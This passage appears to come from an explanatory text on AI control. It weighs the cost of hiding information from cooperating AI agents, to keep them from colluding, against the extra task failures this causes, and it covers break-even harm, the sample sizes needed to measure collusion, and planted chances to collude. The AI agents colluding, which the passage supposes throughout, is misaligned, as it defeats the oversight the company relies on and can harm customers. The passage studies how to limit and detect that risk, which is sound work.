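The last row matters most for the payment service, because a missed dependency can charge customers twice, just as a dishonest repair can. In the example, compartments cause 6 extra failures and prevent 0.5 cases of collusion per 100 tasks. If more than one in 12 of the extra failures goes unnoticed and does as much harm as collusion would, compartments make harm more likely overall, and no value of *H* justifies them. The company should therefore test the combined work before it goes live, regardless of what it hides from the agents.

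A company that is unsure how much collusion its compartments prevent should use the expected reduction to calculate the break-even harm. Suppose the reduction is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.5 points, so the break-even harm is still 1,600. The company shouldn't average the break-even harms for the two cases, which are about 8,000 and 890.

It is easier to measure how much compartments reduce task success than how much they reduce collusion. The company would need to run about 500 tasks with compartments and 500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 84%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in the collusion rate from 0.6% to 0.1%, it would need about 2,200 of each, even if it could recognise every case of collusion. It can get an answer sooner by planting tempting opportunities to collude,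 but then it also has to estimate how often such opportunities arise in real work.

The company can also do this calculation for each secret separately. Suppose hiding the agents' names contributes 0.1 to the total cost of 8 and 0.05 points to the 0.5-point reduction in collusion. Hiding the names is then worthwhile if the harm from collusion exceeds 200. The remaining secrets cost 7.9 and reduce collusion by 0.45 points, so they are worthwhile only if the harm exceeds about 1,760. For a task where the harm would be 1,000, the company should hide the names and let the agents see each other's work.
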